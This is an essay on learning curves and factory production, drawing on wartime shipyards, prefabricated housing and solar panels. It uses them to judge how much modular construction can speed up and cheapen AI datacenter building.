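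When a main plant ran out of workers, it moved work to feeder plants. Datacenter builders do something similar when they can't find enough electricians and buy pre-wired rooms instead. Ilzetzki's evidence is a reason to expect more prefabrication where labour on site is short, and a builder with no shortage may never adopt it. However, his finding covers shortages a plant manager could do something about, and the *Peary*'s builders couldn't fix their lack of engines by reorganising the yard.

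Experts underestimated what the United States could build. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft over the war, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. It built about twice that many in 1944 alone.

A sudden build-up does not necessarily make industry as a whole more productive. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, fell by 5.1% a year across American manufacturing from 1941 to 1945, a total loss of almost a fifth. A bomber plant can improve quickly from a poor start, but its learning curve does not include the efficiency the economy loses when the plant replaces a car factory.

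### Did the yards forget?

If Argote and colleagues were right that experience fades fast, a builder who pauses loses most of what they learned through practice. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge accumulates in economies. Hidalgo puts Argote and colleagues' estimate of the loss at 15 to 25% a month and a later estimate by Thompson at 3 to 6%. After a year without building anything, a yard would keep between 3 and 14% of its experience on the first estimate and between 48 and 69% on the second.

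Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the primary records and concluded that forgetting was much slower than previously reported and "may well be zero". The new data let him control for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a different vessel needs more labor hours for a while, and an analyst who treats the two vessels as the same product will mistake that increase for forgetting.

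There is a similar argument about aircraft. *Learning and Forgetting*, described in the last section, found that experience at Lockheed faded. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports a reply by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Two of them had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what happened on its assembly line when production slowed.

They first looked at strikes, when workers are away but supervisors keep the line going. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around a strike and then quickly returned to normal. They then modelled the cost of the MD-80 airliner using factors that earlier studies had left out: parts shortages, strikes, and grounded aircraft, for which airlines may demand parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained the periods of high cost well, and forgetting explained little more.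 For Lockheed they had to use a stand-in for parts shortages, but forgetting explained less there too.

A strike is a weak test of what happens when a company stops for a year and its supervisors find other jobs. The reply is more persuasive about the other cost increases, which happened while production was running but parts were missing. It also suggests another explanation for Boeing's B-17 plant, where hours per plane rose in late 1944 as output fell. Lafond and colleagues found that this pattern didn't generalise to their much larger set of wartime products. When they allowed experience to fade, they attributed somewhat more of the improvement to time, but the fit barely improved.

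So yards probably didn't forget quickly, but slow forgetting is hard to rule out. How much forgetting matters depends on how output is changing. If experience fades by a fixed percentage each month, a yard that builds a steady 20 ships a month eventually loses as much experience as it gains. At 5% a month, that happens when its remaining experience is worth 400 ships, and at 20%, when it is worth 100. After that, building more ships at the same rate brings no further savings.

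If monthly output keeps growing by a constant percentage, the experience that remains eventually grows by the same percentage, whatever the rate of forgetting. Forgetting then makes each unit somewhat more expensive but doesn't slow the rate at which costs fall. Datacenter builders are in this position now because the AI capacity sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, but they wouldn't be if orders levelled off.

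## What happened when houses were built in factories?

Homebuilders seldom get to build one design in one place for years, as wartime shipyards did, because each house stands on a different plot, and crews and plans change from job to job. Datacenter builders have some of the same problems. Since the 1940s, companies and governments have repeatedly tried to move housebuilding into factories. Some factories made much cheaper homes, and Sweden now prefabricates most of its houses. But two of the best-known American companies to try it went bankrupt, and costs have shown little sign of the steady fall that Wright's law predicts.

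### Sixty years with little progress

Building an American house takes about as much labour per square foot as it did in the 1960s. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025), by Brian Potter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives 85 hours per 100 square feet of floor in 1962 and about 86.5 now. Carmakers, by contrast, went from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to around 25 in 2020, according to *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

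Productivity looks worse when it is measured in money. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that it declined for decades. By 2020, value added per worker was roughly 40% below its 1970 level, according to *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* (2026). Potter notes that much of the fall comes from the price index Goolsbee and Syverson used, which rose much faster than other indexes of construction cost. Counting hours avoids that problem but misses improvements in the house, such as better protection against wind and earthquakes. Productivity was probably closer to flat than to 40% lower.

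D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, found that homes built per construction worker barely changed from 1900 to 1940, rose sharply until 1970 and then fell steeply. Some of the big post-war builders achieved factory-like repetition on the building site. Vernon describes subdivisions of thousands of nearly identical houses, where each worker had a single job. Crews finished a house in under 90 days for 20 to 30% less than comparable models, although the cost of equipment such as sawmills offset part of the saving.

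D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use rules for ending the boom. They argue that the rules keep projects small, which keeps firms small, and that small firms invest less in technology. A brief on their research for the Cato Institute reports that homebuilders with 500 or more employees build four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Assuming that half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal, D'Amico and colleagues estimate that homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their sizes matched those of manufacturers. Potter also points out that renovation now makes up nearly half of residential construction spending, about double its share in 1970, so many of the workers counted in measures of homes per employee aren't building new homes. And construction costs were already rising at least as fast as inflation in the early 20th century, before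 most land-use rules existed.

In the earlier *Where are my damn learning curves?*, Potter found construction's missing learning curve within individual projects. A 1965 United Nations report on repetitive building in a dozen countries showed that crews usually built later floors faster than earlier ones, and later copies of a building faster than the first, though each new building set them back slightly. On another project, a one-week Easter holiday clearly reduced productivity. Potter concludes that a new site, with a new crew and a new design, resets the curve almost completely.

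Housing has also had few doublings in cumulative production. The United States had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built just over 100 million since, which is fewer than two doublings in about 70 years. Even if each doubling had cut costs by 10%, costs would have fallen by only about a sixth.

### Lustron, Operation Breakthrough and Katerra

The Lustron Corporation made steel houses from 1948 to 1950 in a former warplane factory in Columbus, Ohio. The plant covered a million square feet and had about 8 miles of conveyors, according to the American Ceramic Society. It shipped each house as a kit of more than 3,000 parts, so crews still did a lot of the assembly on site.

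Lustron planned to charge $7,000 a house, and the federal government lent it $15.5 million in June 1947, according to *Metal Homes for the Atomic Age*. By late 1949 the average price had reached about $10,500. The company had made nearly 2,700 houses when it went bankrupt in 1950 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The 1947 loan alone comes to about $5,700 per house.

Operation Breakthrough was a federal attempt to create a market for factory-built houses that ran from 1969 to the mid-1970s. The US housing department, HUD, chose 22 producers from over 200 competitors. Some made concrete or wood-framed modules, and others used largely plastic or metal. They built more than 2,900 prototype homes on nine sites, according to HUD's *Operation Breakthrough*. A later HUD account mentions 45 combinations of producer and building type, or about 65 homes for each, which is too few to learn much from.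 HUD then aimed for 25,000 homes in volume production, and producers had completed 18,000 by March 1976.

GAO concluded in *Operation Breakthrough* (1976) that the programme of that name had not proved most of its building methods marketable. It blamed falling housing demand, the suspension of federal mortgage subsidies, and the fact that some of the building systems had no potential to save money. In 1968 HUD had argued, in a passage Rupnik (2026) quoted in testimony to Congress, that only institutional constraints, and not technology or cost, held back industrialised building. GAO's finding on cost counts against that view, though the programme did encourage useful changes to building codes.

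Katerra, a start-up founded in 2015, tried to be architect, engineer, manufacturer and contractor at once. Its Phoenix factory made whole walls with the windows, insulation, wiring and plumbing already installed, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. With less work left to do on site, the company planned to put up the frame of one Californian project with 25 workers, where a competitor had bid 150.

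Katerra raised around $2 billion and booked billions of dollars in orders, according to Axios' *Softbank-backed Katerra's collapse is a failure of pattern-matching* (2021), but it filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. Its Spokane factory and its assets in Tracy, California, sold for a combined total of about $71 million. Katerra had also bought three firms in 2018, expanded into India and Saudi Arabia, and lost projects to the pandemic, so its collapse is weaker evidence against building houses in factories than the size of the loss suggests.

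### Manufactured homes and Sweden

Manufactured homes, which Americans called mobile homes until 1980, are the clearest success. A factory builds the entire house on a steel chassis in days, and a truck tows it to its plot, where little work remains beyond setting it down and connecting it to utilities. In 1973 the industry shipped 580,000 of them, or 22% of all new American housing units.

Manufactured homes are also cheap. In 2025, the average one cost $85,160, or about $55 per square foot, according to Census figures. The average single-family home cost about $175 per square foot, including land. Potter estimates that construction makes up around 60% of a new home's price, or about $105 per square foot. A manufactured home costs roughly half as much per square foot, though it is usually plainer. Since the factory work is often fairly manual, Potter attributes much of the saving to a stable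 process that the factory can keep improving.

Shipments fell 63% between 1973 and 1975, and 40% of manufacturers went out of business, even though the homes were cheap. Credit is a better explanation than the federal building code, which some economists blame. The code was authorised in 1974 but took effect in 1976, according to HUD, after the collapse, and dealers estimated that it added only about 4% to the price. Lenders had financed buyers who couldn't afford the payments, and in early 1975 they were repossessing 10,000 to 20,000 homes a month, which then competed with new ones. The same thing happened in the late 1990s. In 2021 the industry shipped 106,000 homes, about 6% of the total.

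Factory building became normal in Sweden. Potter's *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?* reports that about 85% of single-family homes and 30 to 40% of multifamily buildings there are factory-built. The 85% figure probably overstates how much work has moved off site, because Architizer gives nearly the same number, 84%, for detached homes with prefabricated *elements*, which could be as little as wall panels. Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track* attributes the spread of factory building to consistent codes and contracts and a nationwide network of supporting firms.

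Potter sees little evidence that prefabrication has raised productivity or lowered costs for Swedish single-family homes. He finds the evidence for apartment buildings somewhat better but isn't confident in it. Sweden shows that an industry can move into factories and stay there without getting much cheaper.

### Why the gains were small

Factory building saves time mainly because workers can make the modules while the groundwork is being done. For example, if a conventional apartment block needs 5 months of groundwork and then 9 months of building, it takes 14 months. If the modules are ready when the groundwork ends, and crews need 3 months to join and finish them, the project takes 8 months. This 43% saving is in line with the 40 to 50% that modular companies claim, according to Wolf Street's *Modular Construction* (2021). But if a queue at the factory delays the modules by six months,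 the project takes 14 months again. One owner told Wolf Street that his modular project took as long as conventional construction and cost as much. Researchers at Berkeley's Terner Center estimate that factory-built housing can cut construction time by 20 to 50%, and labour and material costs by 10 to 20%, under the right conditions.

Building houses in factories reduces cost less than construction time because it adds work. Potter explains that the factory must divide the building into pieces small enough to ship, strengthen them for the journey, and add connectors to join them on site. Trucking also limits a factory's market to roughly a day's drive, so dozens of plants make manufactured homes and each serves a small area. In 1972 HUD called the cost of transporting modules one of the greatest single drawbacks of industrialised housing. About half the cost of a house is materials such as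 lumber and drywall, which efficient factories already make about as cheaply as anyone can.

Local rules break up the market further. The United States has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, and design requirements also change with soil, climate and earthquake risk. Manufactured homes avoided some of this variation because the federal code overrides local building codes, and HUD credits that uniformity with lowering manufacturing costs. But many towns still used zoning to keep the homes out.

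Researchers disagree about how much buyers' tastes matter. Vernon thinks the post-war subdivisions lost their economies of scale when consumers wanted more varied houses. Potter finds little evidence for this and gives more weight to differences in sites and rules. Manufactured homes support Potter's view, because hundreds of thousands of buyers a year accepted standard models when the price was low enough. Developers may be harder to please than families. Ken Lowney, an architect experienced with prefabricated apartments, told Construction Dive that most modular companies have tried to sell a fixed set of floor plans and that "no one ever sticks to it".

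Swings in demand hurt factories more than builders who work on site, because a contractor can lay off crews but a factory still has to pay for its building and machines. A plant that makes 1,000 homes a year and has $10 million in annual fixed costs spends $10,000 per home on those costs. If its orders fall 63%, as mobile home shipments did, that rises to $27,000 per home, and the plant has to raise prices when there are fewer buyers.

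### Buildings that went up in days

In 2015 the Chinese company Broad stacked and joined the modules of a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days. That count excludes the foundations and the roughly four and a half months its factory had spent making the modules.

The stronger case is Huoshenshan Hospital in Wuhan, which had room for about 1,000 patients. In early 2020 builders finished it about ten days after they began levelling the ground. That time includes the groundwork but not most of the manufacturing, because the wards used prefabricated rooms of a standard type. The designers started from the plans of a hospital built in Beijing during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Thousands of people worked around the clock, and the government didn't make the project wait for ordinary permits. The hospital shows that a builder with stocked modules, an existing design and official backing can finish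 even the site work in days, though few commercial projects have all of these.

### Which limits apply to datacenters?

| Limit on factory-built housing | Does it apply to datacenters? |
|---|---|
| Many small buyers | Mostly no. A few companies order hundreds of megawatts at a time, so one customer can keep a factory busy. |
| Every project differs | Partly. One campus can hold many identical halls, but new chips change the power and cooling equipment every year or two. |
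| Few doublings of output | No. AI capacity is growing far faster than the housing stock. |
| Bulky, low-value loads | Partly. Modules are still large, but a room full of switchgear is worth far more per truckload than a bedroom. |
| Idle factories when demand falls | Yes. With so few buyers, one cancelled programme could empty a plant. |
| Site work | Yes. Crews must still grade the land and pour foundations on site. |
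| Local permits | Yes. No federal code overrides local rules as it does for manufactured homes. |

The closest housing parallel to a large AI campus is probably the post-war subdivision, where one builder repeated the same design across a large site. Those builders made their gains largely without moving assembly into a factory, so datacenter companies may get some of the gains they hope for from modules simply by building the same hall many times.

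Finishing early is also worth far more to a datacenter owner than to a homebuyer. A family that moves in a month early saves a month's rent, while a hall of chips left idle for a month loses millions of dollars in value. Modules that cost more than site work seldom paid for themselves in housing, but they can in datacenters if the power and chips are ready when the building is.

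## Why did solar panels get cheaper so quickly?

Solar panels avoid most of the problems that stopped factory-built houses from getting much cheaper. A factory can make millions of panels to one design, and the same design works in India and in Switzerland. Prices have fallen by about a quarter with each doubling of cumulative output. But most of the savings came from research and larger factories rather than from manufacturing experience. The cost of installing panels has also fallen more slowly than the cost of making them.

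### How far the price fell

The price of solar panels fell by 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments between 1976 and 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. Philipps and Warmuth (2026) estimate 26.7% in *Photovoltaics Report*, and RMI, an energy research group, estimates 24%. Older studies found about 20%. At the end of 2025, panels sold for around $0.09 per watt of peak output. Manufacturers shipped 706 GW that year, up from 703 GW in 2024, bringing the all-time total to 3,178 GW.

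The learning rate depends heavily on which years an analyst picks. From 2006 to 2025 it was 40.8%, but that period began during a silicon shortage that had raised prices and ended in a glut that had lowered them.

The learning curve fits single years badly. In 2023 manufacturers shipped 502 GW and prices fell 50%, according to pv magazine (2024). Those shipments raised the cumulative total by about 40%, or half a doubling. At a 26% learning rate, that growth should have lowered prices by only 13.5%. In 2025 prices should have fallen 10%, but they rose 9% after the Chinese government intervened in the market.

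### Where the savings came from

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, avoided these swings by studying what panels cost to make. That cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They described it with an equation, which in simplified form is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × yield)

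Yield is the share of production without faults. Factory costs cover electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation. The equation assumes that factory costs per panel fall by 17% each time the size of the factory doubles.

Several variables changed at once and they multiply one another, so Kavlak and colleagues estimated each variable's contribution by multiplying the typical size of the costs it affects by the logarithm of the factor by which it changed. For example, efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. It affects every cost, and together those costs were typically about $12.30 per watt over the period. The natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49, so they attributed about $6 of the $25 fall to efficiency.

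| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 | Process they credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | Spillover from the chip industry, later scale |
| Thinner silicon wafers and less waste | 15% | 8% | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% | Research |
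| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% | Scale |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | Repetition |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% | Unclear |

Over the whole period, research accounts for 59% of the fall in cost, scale for 22% and repetition for 7%. Most of the rest came from the chip industry, which had worked out how to grow and slice silicon crystals and sold its rejected wafers to solar companies. Kavlak and colleagues define repetition as small improvements that come from repeating routine production, and the only change they put in this category is the rise in yield from 75% to 95%. That rise alone would have cut costs by about a fifth, while the actual fall was 96%.

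Dividing the cost decline among its causes takes judgement. For example, practice on the factory floor may also have helped manufacturers make larger wafers and waste less silicon, which would raise the share attributed to repetition. Kavlak and colleagues tried other ways of sorting the causes and found the same broad ranking.

The whole-period column mostly reflects the early years, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. Costs fell another 74% after that, and larger factories became the biggest single cause. A typical plant's annual output grew from 13 MW of panels in 2001 to 1,000 MW in 2012. Using the same categories, scale and research each explain a little under half of the later fall.

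Growing sales still helped lower costs by funding private research and justifying bigger plants. Assuming that companies paid for half of the research, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that subsidies and other policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the total fall in cost. Costs therefore tracked cumulative output closely, even though manufacturing practice caused little of the decline.

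A datacenter company that orders the same power room a hundred times may therefore gain less from the repetition than from giving its supplier enough orders to justify a large factory. The savings from scale come as soon as that factory is running near capacity, while savings from research take longer because someone first has to find a better design.

### Why small, identical products get cheaper faster

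A gigawatt of solar takes more than two million panels at ITRPV's average of 462 watts per panel, while a gigawatt of nuclear power takes one large reactor. A panel maker has therefore doubled its cumulative output 21 times by its first gigawatt, when a reactor builder has yet to double its own.

*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compared published learning rates for 41 technologies, which ranged from −2% for pumped hydro storage to 39% for central air conditioners. In the paper's fitted trend, the learning rate falls by 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in unit size, from more than 17% for units under 10 kilowatts to less than 11% for units over 100 megawatts. If two technologies started at the same cost, the one with an 11% learning rate would be four times as expensive as the one with a 17%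 rate after 20 doublings of cumulative production.

Unit size explained only 22% of the variation, though, and Sweerts and colleagues warn that the underlying studies calculated their rates in different ways. The usual learning rate also mixes savings from making more units with savings from making each unit bigger. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) removed the savings from bigger units and measured how much cost fell with each doubling in the number of units. Costs still fell more per doubling for smaller technologies, and unit size explained a third of the variation.

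Wilson and colleagues also studied cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. Overruns tended to increase with project size for hydro, nuclear and thermal plants, but decrease with size for solar and wind farms. A large solar farm is many copies of a small one, so building it involves less unfamiliar work. A datacenter campus made of identical halls might have the same advantage.

Size is partly a proxy for other differences between technologies. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) explain learning rates by how complex a design is and how much builders have to customise it. In an interview with David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging complexity by how many other components an engineer has to change after changing one. A phone still works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with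 longer blades may fall apart. This kind of complexity also slows improvement in the trial-and-error model of Wright's law, where each redesign affects a group of connected parts.

Even a simple product needs a complicated production process for its cost to fall far. Schmidt said that making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and engineers can improve each of them while the line is running. Making a stone axe takes about five steps, which leaves little to improve.

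Nuclear reactors have complex, heavily customised designs, and their costs have risen worldwide as companies built more of them. Economists call this negative learning. At a learning rate of −10%, for example, the eighth reactor would cost a third more than the first. Malhotra and Schmidt point out that a country often builds only one or two large plants of a kind, and that their builders may not pass on what they learned to other countries. An engineer with a better idea may wait years to try it on the next plant. South Korea is an exception, and *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites evidence of successful local learning there.

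A datacenter power room probably falls between a solar panel and a nuclear reactor. It has many interacting parts, but a builder can keep most of them the same from one hall to the next.

### Panels and building sites

The panel is only part of the cost of a solar project. Crews also have to mount and wire it, and the owner needs permits and a grid connection. Savings in a panel factory reach every country that buys the panels, so countries that adopted solar later benefited from the high prices Germany paid for early solar power. Because the cost of site work depends on local labour, rules and competition, Atouife and Jenkins think it reasonable to assume that experience in one country does little to lower that cost in another. Rooftop solar's non-equipment costs are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

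Atouife and Jenkins modelled this split for electrolysis plants, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. They assumed a 20% learning rate for the stack, the factory-made core of the plant, and 10% for the supporting equipment and construction work, which make up most of the cost. These rates are assumptions based on other technologies, but modelling the parts separately is useful for anything partly factory-made.

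Suppose a project costs $100, of which $60 is equipment from a factory that sells worldwide and $40 is site work. Equipment costs fall 20% with each doubling of world output. Site costs fall 10% with each doubling of regional output, which doubles half as often as world output.

| World doublings | Regional doublings | Equipment | Site work | Total | Site share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60.00 | $40.00 | $100.00 | 40% |
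| 4 | 2 | $24.58 | $32.40 | $56.98 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | $10.07 | $26.24 | $36.31 | 72% |
| 12 | 6 | $4.12 | $21.26 | $25.38 | 84% |

After 12 world doublings, making the equipment free would cut the project's cost by only 16%. Applying the 20% rate to the whole project would have given a predicted total of $6.87, about a quarter of the actual total.

The builder can cut costs further by moving site work into the factory. If half of the remaining $26.24 of site work moves after the eighth doubling, and its cost then falls as fast as the equipment's, the total after the twelfth is $20.13 instead of $25.38. Atouife and Jenkins similarly recommend standardising complete plant designs so that more of the cost benefits from worldwide experience. But the cost of the moved work might not fall that fast. When home builders moved work into factories, it didn't start to get cheaper the way solar panels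 did.

Forecasts also depend on which products' output counts as experience. One newer type of electrolyser stack had only about 1 GW in service, while all types together had 24 GW. At a 20% learning rate, if the newer type improves only with its own output, halving its cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about 9 GW and $3 billion of spending on stacks. If all types share one curve, it takes $60 billion, because each doubling requires much more output. The same question applies to power and cooling modules for AI datacenters. If they share a curve with decades of ordinary electrical equipment, a few hundred units will hardly lower their cost.

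### How quickly output grew

Philipps and Warmuth estimate that the solar market grows about 27% a year, doubling roughly every three years. In 2024 shipments rose 40%, fast enough to double in about two years. Sales of AI computing power are doubling every nine months, so AI companies are asking their suppliers to grow much faster than the solar industry did in these years.

Solar's fast growth also ran into a silicon shortage from 2005 to 2008. Until the mid-2000s, the industry mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected. Around 2006 it began buying more silicon than the chip industry did, and prices surged until producers had added enough capacity. Panel makers could add production lines during the shortage, but they couldn't run them without silicon.

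More recently the industry has had too much manufacturing capacity. At the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 GW of panels a year, roughly twice the 706 GW they shipped that year. Developers installed 668 GW of those shipments. Some of the rest replaced panels at existing sites, and some was in warehouses or in transit. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, dates the extreme overcapacity to 2023. According to PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025*, leading Chinese companies spent years making more panels than developers could install, then cut prices repeatedly to compete with one another.

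Idle factories help buyers in a hurry because output can rise without new plants, but they are bad for the owners. *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026) reports net losses at more than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers. In September 2026 China moved to curb sales below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Suppliers of datacenter modules are unlikely to keep that much spare capacity unless their customers pay for it.

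New American solar-cell factories depend on Chinese equipment, according to *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs* by the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the machines that grow silicon crystals, slice them into wafers and turn the wafers into cells. If those controls take effect, an American company could finish its factory building and still have to wait for the equipment.

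## How much of a datacenter is made in factories now, and how much time does it save?

Prefabricated and modular pieces make up 40 to 60% of an average datacenter's parts, and 80 to 85% in some leading companies' designs, according to surveys in McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*. But builders often use these pieces in otherwise conventional projects, so a high share of factory-made parts doesn't guarantee a short schedule.

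The most detailed estimate, by Bontigui and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, is that a builder who moves as much work as possible into factories would finish construction in about 14 months instead of 22. Vendors advertise larger savings, up to about 92%, mostly because they time a smaller part of the job.

Prefabrication means making any part of a building off site. Modular construction is a type of prefabrication in which self-contained units, such as power rooms, arrive complete and crews join them on site. A factory-made wall panel is prefabricated but not modular. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 sites that use one or the other, with over 61 GW of capacity. It expects modular designs to account for more than 30% of running capacity by the end of 2028.

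### Too few electricians

The main reason for the shift to factories is a shortage of skilled workers. Bontigui and colleagues forecast that the United States will run short of electricians in 2027, with the worst shortages in states such as Texas and Ohio. Crusoe, which builds and runs AI datacenters, raised wages by 30% to draw workers to its campus in Abilene, Texas, where more than 9,000 people worked at the peak. QTS, which builds datacenters and leases them out, estimates that pressure on labour has raised construction costs by 20 to 30% per megawatt.

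The forecast assumes that each gigawatt will keep needing as much labour as it does now, so it describes what would happen if nobody moved more work off site.

### From a single part to a whole datacenter

Bontigui and colleagues sort factory-made equipment into five levels. Each leaves less for crews to assemble on site than the one above it.

| Level | What the factory ships | Example |
|---|---|---|
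| Component | One piece of equipment | A transformer or a chiller |
| Skid | Several components joined on an open frame | A 2 MW cooling unit that needs two pipe connections and a power feed |
| Module | A skid with walls and a roof | Schneider Electric's 500-kilowatt power room |
| Container | A module the size of a shipping container | Crusoe's 1 MW Spark unit |
| Prefabricated block | Sections that join into a large part of a datacenter, or all of it | Vertiv's 12.5 MW OneCore pod |

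Most suppliers sell power and cooling units. Power rooms suit factories especially well because they contain many separate pieces in a well-defined order.

Building a complete datacenter in a container is an old idea. Wade Vinson, an Nvidia engineer, said in a 2025 speech that he had worked on modular datacenters 25 years earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA's Vision for AI Factories*. Containers mostly served buyers who needed a small datacenter quickly, often at a remote or industrial site. They are easy to ship, but their fixed size limits how much equipment they hold, so suppliers developed larger blocks that ship in sections.

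Factories also make walls and frames, although much of the recent time saved on shells came from simpler buildings. CloudHQ used factory-made concrete panels for a two-storey datacenter in Virginia, which took 18 to 20 months to deliver. At Cedar Rapids, Iowa, QTS bolted together steel frames for a 420 MW phase, and had the frame up about five months after breaking ground and the broader building in about 11. The two companies may define a delivered building differently, but the difference in time is large. The simpler design takes up more land, which matters less where land is cheap.

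### What each company's programme shortens

Meta has gone furthest in simplifying the shell. At its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, it houses servers in fabric-covered halls with aluminium frames, each covering about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square metres). *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) reports that each hall takes about three months to build. Satellite images showed eight standing by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced them, although Bontigui and colleagues elsewhere count six. The campus's first five permanent buildings took two to three years.

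That comparison overstates the benefit of tents, because they shorten only the shell stage. Meta still has to install power and cooling, connect the utility supply and test everything. SemiAnalysis estimates that a conventional shell takes 2.5 to 4.5 months, so a three-month tent saves little unless the three months also include foundations. A tent also won't last as long as a steel or concrete building.

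Compass, which builds datacenters to lease, puts up a building's frame and roof in 18 to 21 days. SemiAnalysis estimates that Compass makes 70 to 85% of each building off site. That may be too high, because Compass casts its concrete panels in plants on its own campuses. Compass also saves time on fit-out, because it buys standard 1.25 MW power units from Schneider and has a deal with Siemens for up to 1,500 switchgear skids over five years.

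For each building at Abilene, Crusoe used about 672 factory-made wall panels. The factory made them in under 40 days, and crews installed 15 to 20 a day, which helped make each building weatherproof in under eight weeks. Crusoe's Spark units replace the shell and most of the fit-out with a single delivery. According to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog, they arrive with power, cooling and racks installed and can be running in as little as three months. Crusoe has installed four at a site in Nevada and plans 24, which would total about 24 MW, half the capacity of SemiAnalysis's reference hall.

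QTS saves time before construction by buying equipment before it has a building to put it in. It has about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for batteries, switchgear and cooling equipment, so a new project doesn't have to wait a year or more for them. It also uses the same 1.5 MW power unit across its sites, which shortens fit-out.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is trying to shorten the fit-out of server rooms. Its Project Houdini divides a standard data hall into skids about 45 feet long. The skids come with power distribution, cabling, lighting, and fire and security systems, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026). Internal documents, first reported by Business Insider, set a target of two to three weeks for work that now takes about 15 weeks. By July 2026, AWS had early deployments in Texas and Indiana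 and was aiming for about 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room.

The reported labour saving at AWS is less clear. Shopifreaks reports a saving of up to 50,000 electrician hours per datacenter, while Bontigui and colleagues report more than 50,000 per module. The Times of India's *Amazon plans to do an 'impossible' in data centers* says a whole hall now takes up to 80,000 labour hours to build, so one skid can't plausibly save 50,000. If the saving is per hall, it removes about five-eighths of the work on site.

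Nvidia publishes reference designs, called DSX, that specify the power, cooling, controls and structure of datacenters for its chips. EdgeConneX, a datacenter developer, estimates that a shared design can take a project 30 to 60% of the way to a set of permit documents before engineers adapt it to the site. Factories can then start work earlier, perhaps while the permit is still pending.

In October 2026 Nvidia introduced DSX POD, a design for containers that partner companies build, fill with racks and test before shipping, while site crews prepare the foundations, power and outside connections (NVIDIA, 2026). Each pod holds seven racks, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). Seven racks draw very roughly a megawatt, so a 50 MW hall would need about 50 pods.

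### SemiAnalysis's estimate

Bontigui and colleagues rebuilt the case for modular construction from the bottom up, using their reference 50 MW liquid-cooled hall in the United States.

| Measure | Stick build | Full modular build |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, from groundbreaking to ready for servers | 18–24 months | 12–18 months |
| Whole project, including permitting | 30–35 months or more | 24–30 months |
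| Fit-out labour on site, per MW | 12,000 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Construction cost, per MW | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |

Factory-built modules shorten construction by about 36%, or seven to nine months. The saving is about 30% compared with typical practice today, which already includes some preassembled electrical equipment. A builder who uses only power and cooling skids would take around 17 months, and one who buys complete blocks or containers might take 12. Permitting takes just as long either way, so the whole project shortens by about 23% at the midpoints of the estimates.

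Their estimates for fit-out depend on what it includes. The complete fit-out takes 7 to 11 months. A separate calculation covers moving only the power systems into a factory. Fit-out then falls from 5.5 months to 2.5, and the hall is ready in 13 months instead of 16.7, a saving of 22%. The estimated cost saving is about 5%. These figures can't be mixed with those in the table because the calculation starts from a shorter conventional schedule.

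The saving in labour may matter more than the saving in time. Field hours fall by about 63%, and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. If electricians on site were the only limit, the same number could fit out more than six times as many megawatts. The real gain would be smaller because the module factories also need skilled workers, but a builder could still start more halls, which a shorter schedule alone doesn't guarantee.

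Factory work cuts on-site labor hours more than it shortens the schedule, because crews still have to prepare the ground, connect the modules and test them in order. It saves time by running at the same time as the groundworks, as it did with factory-built housing.

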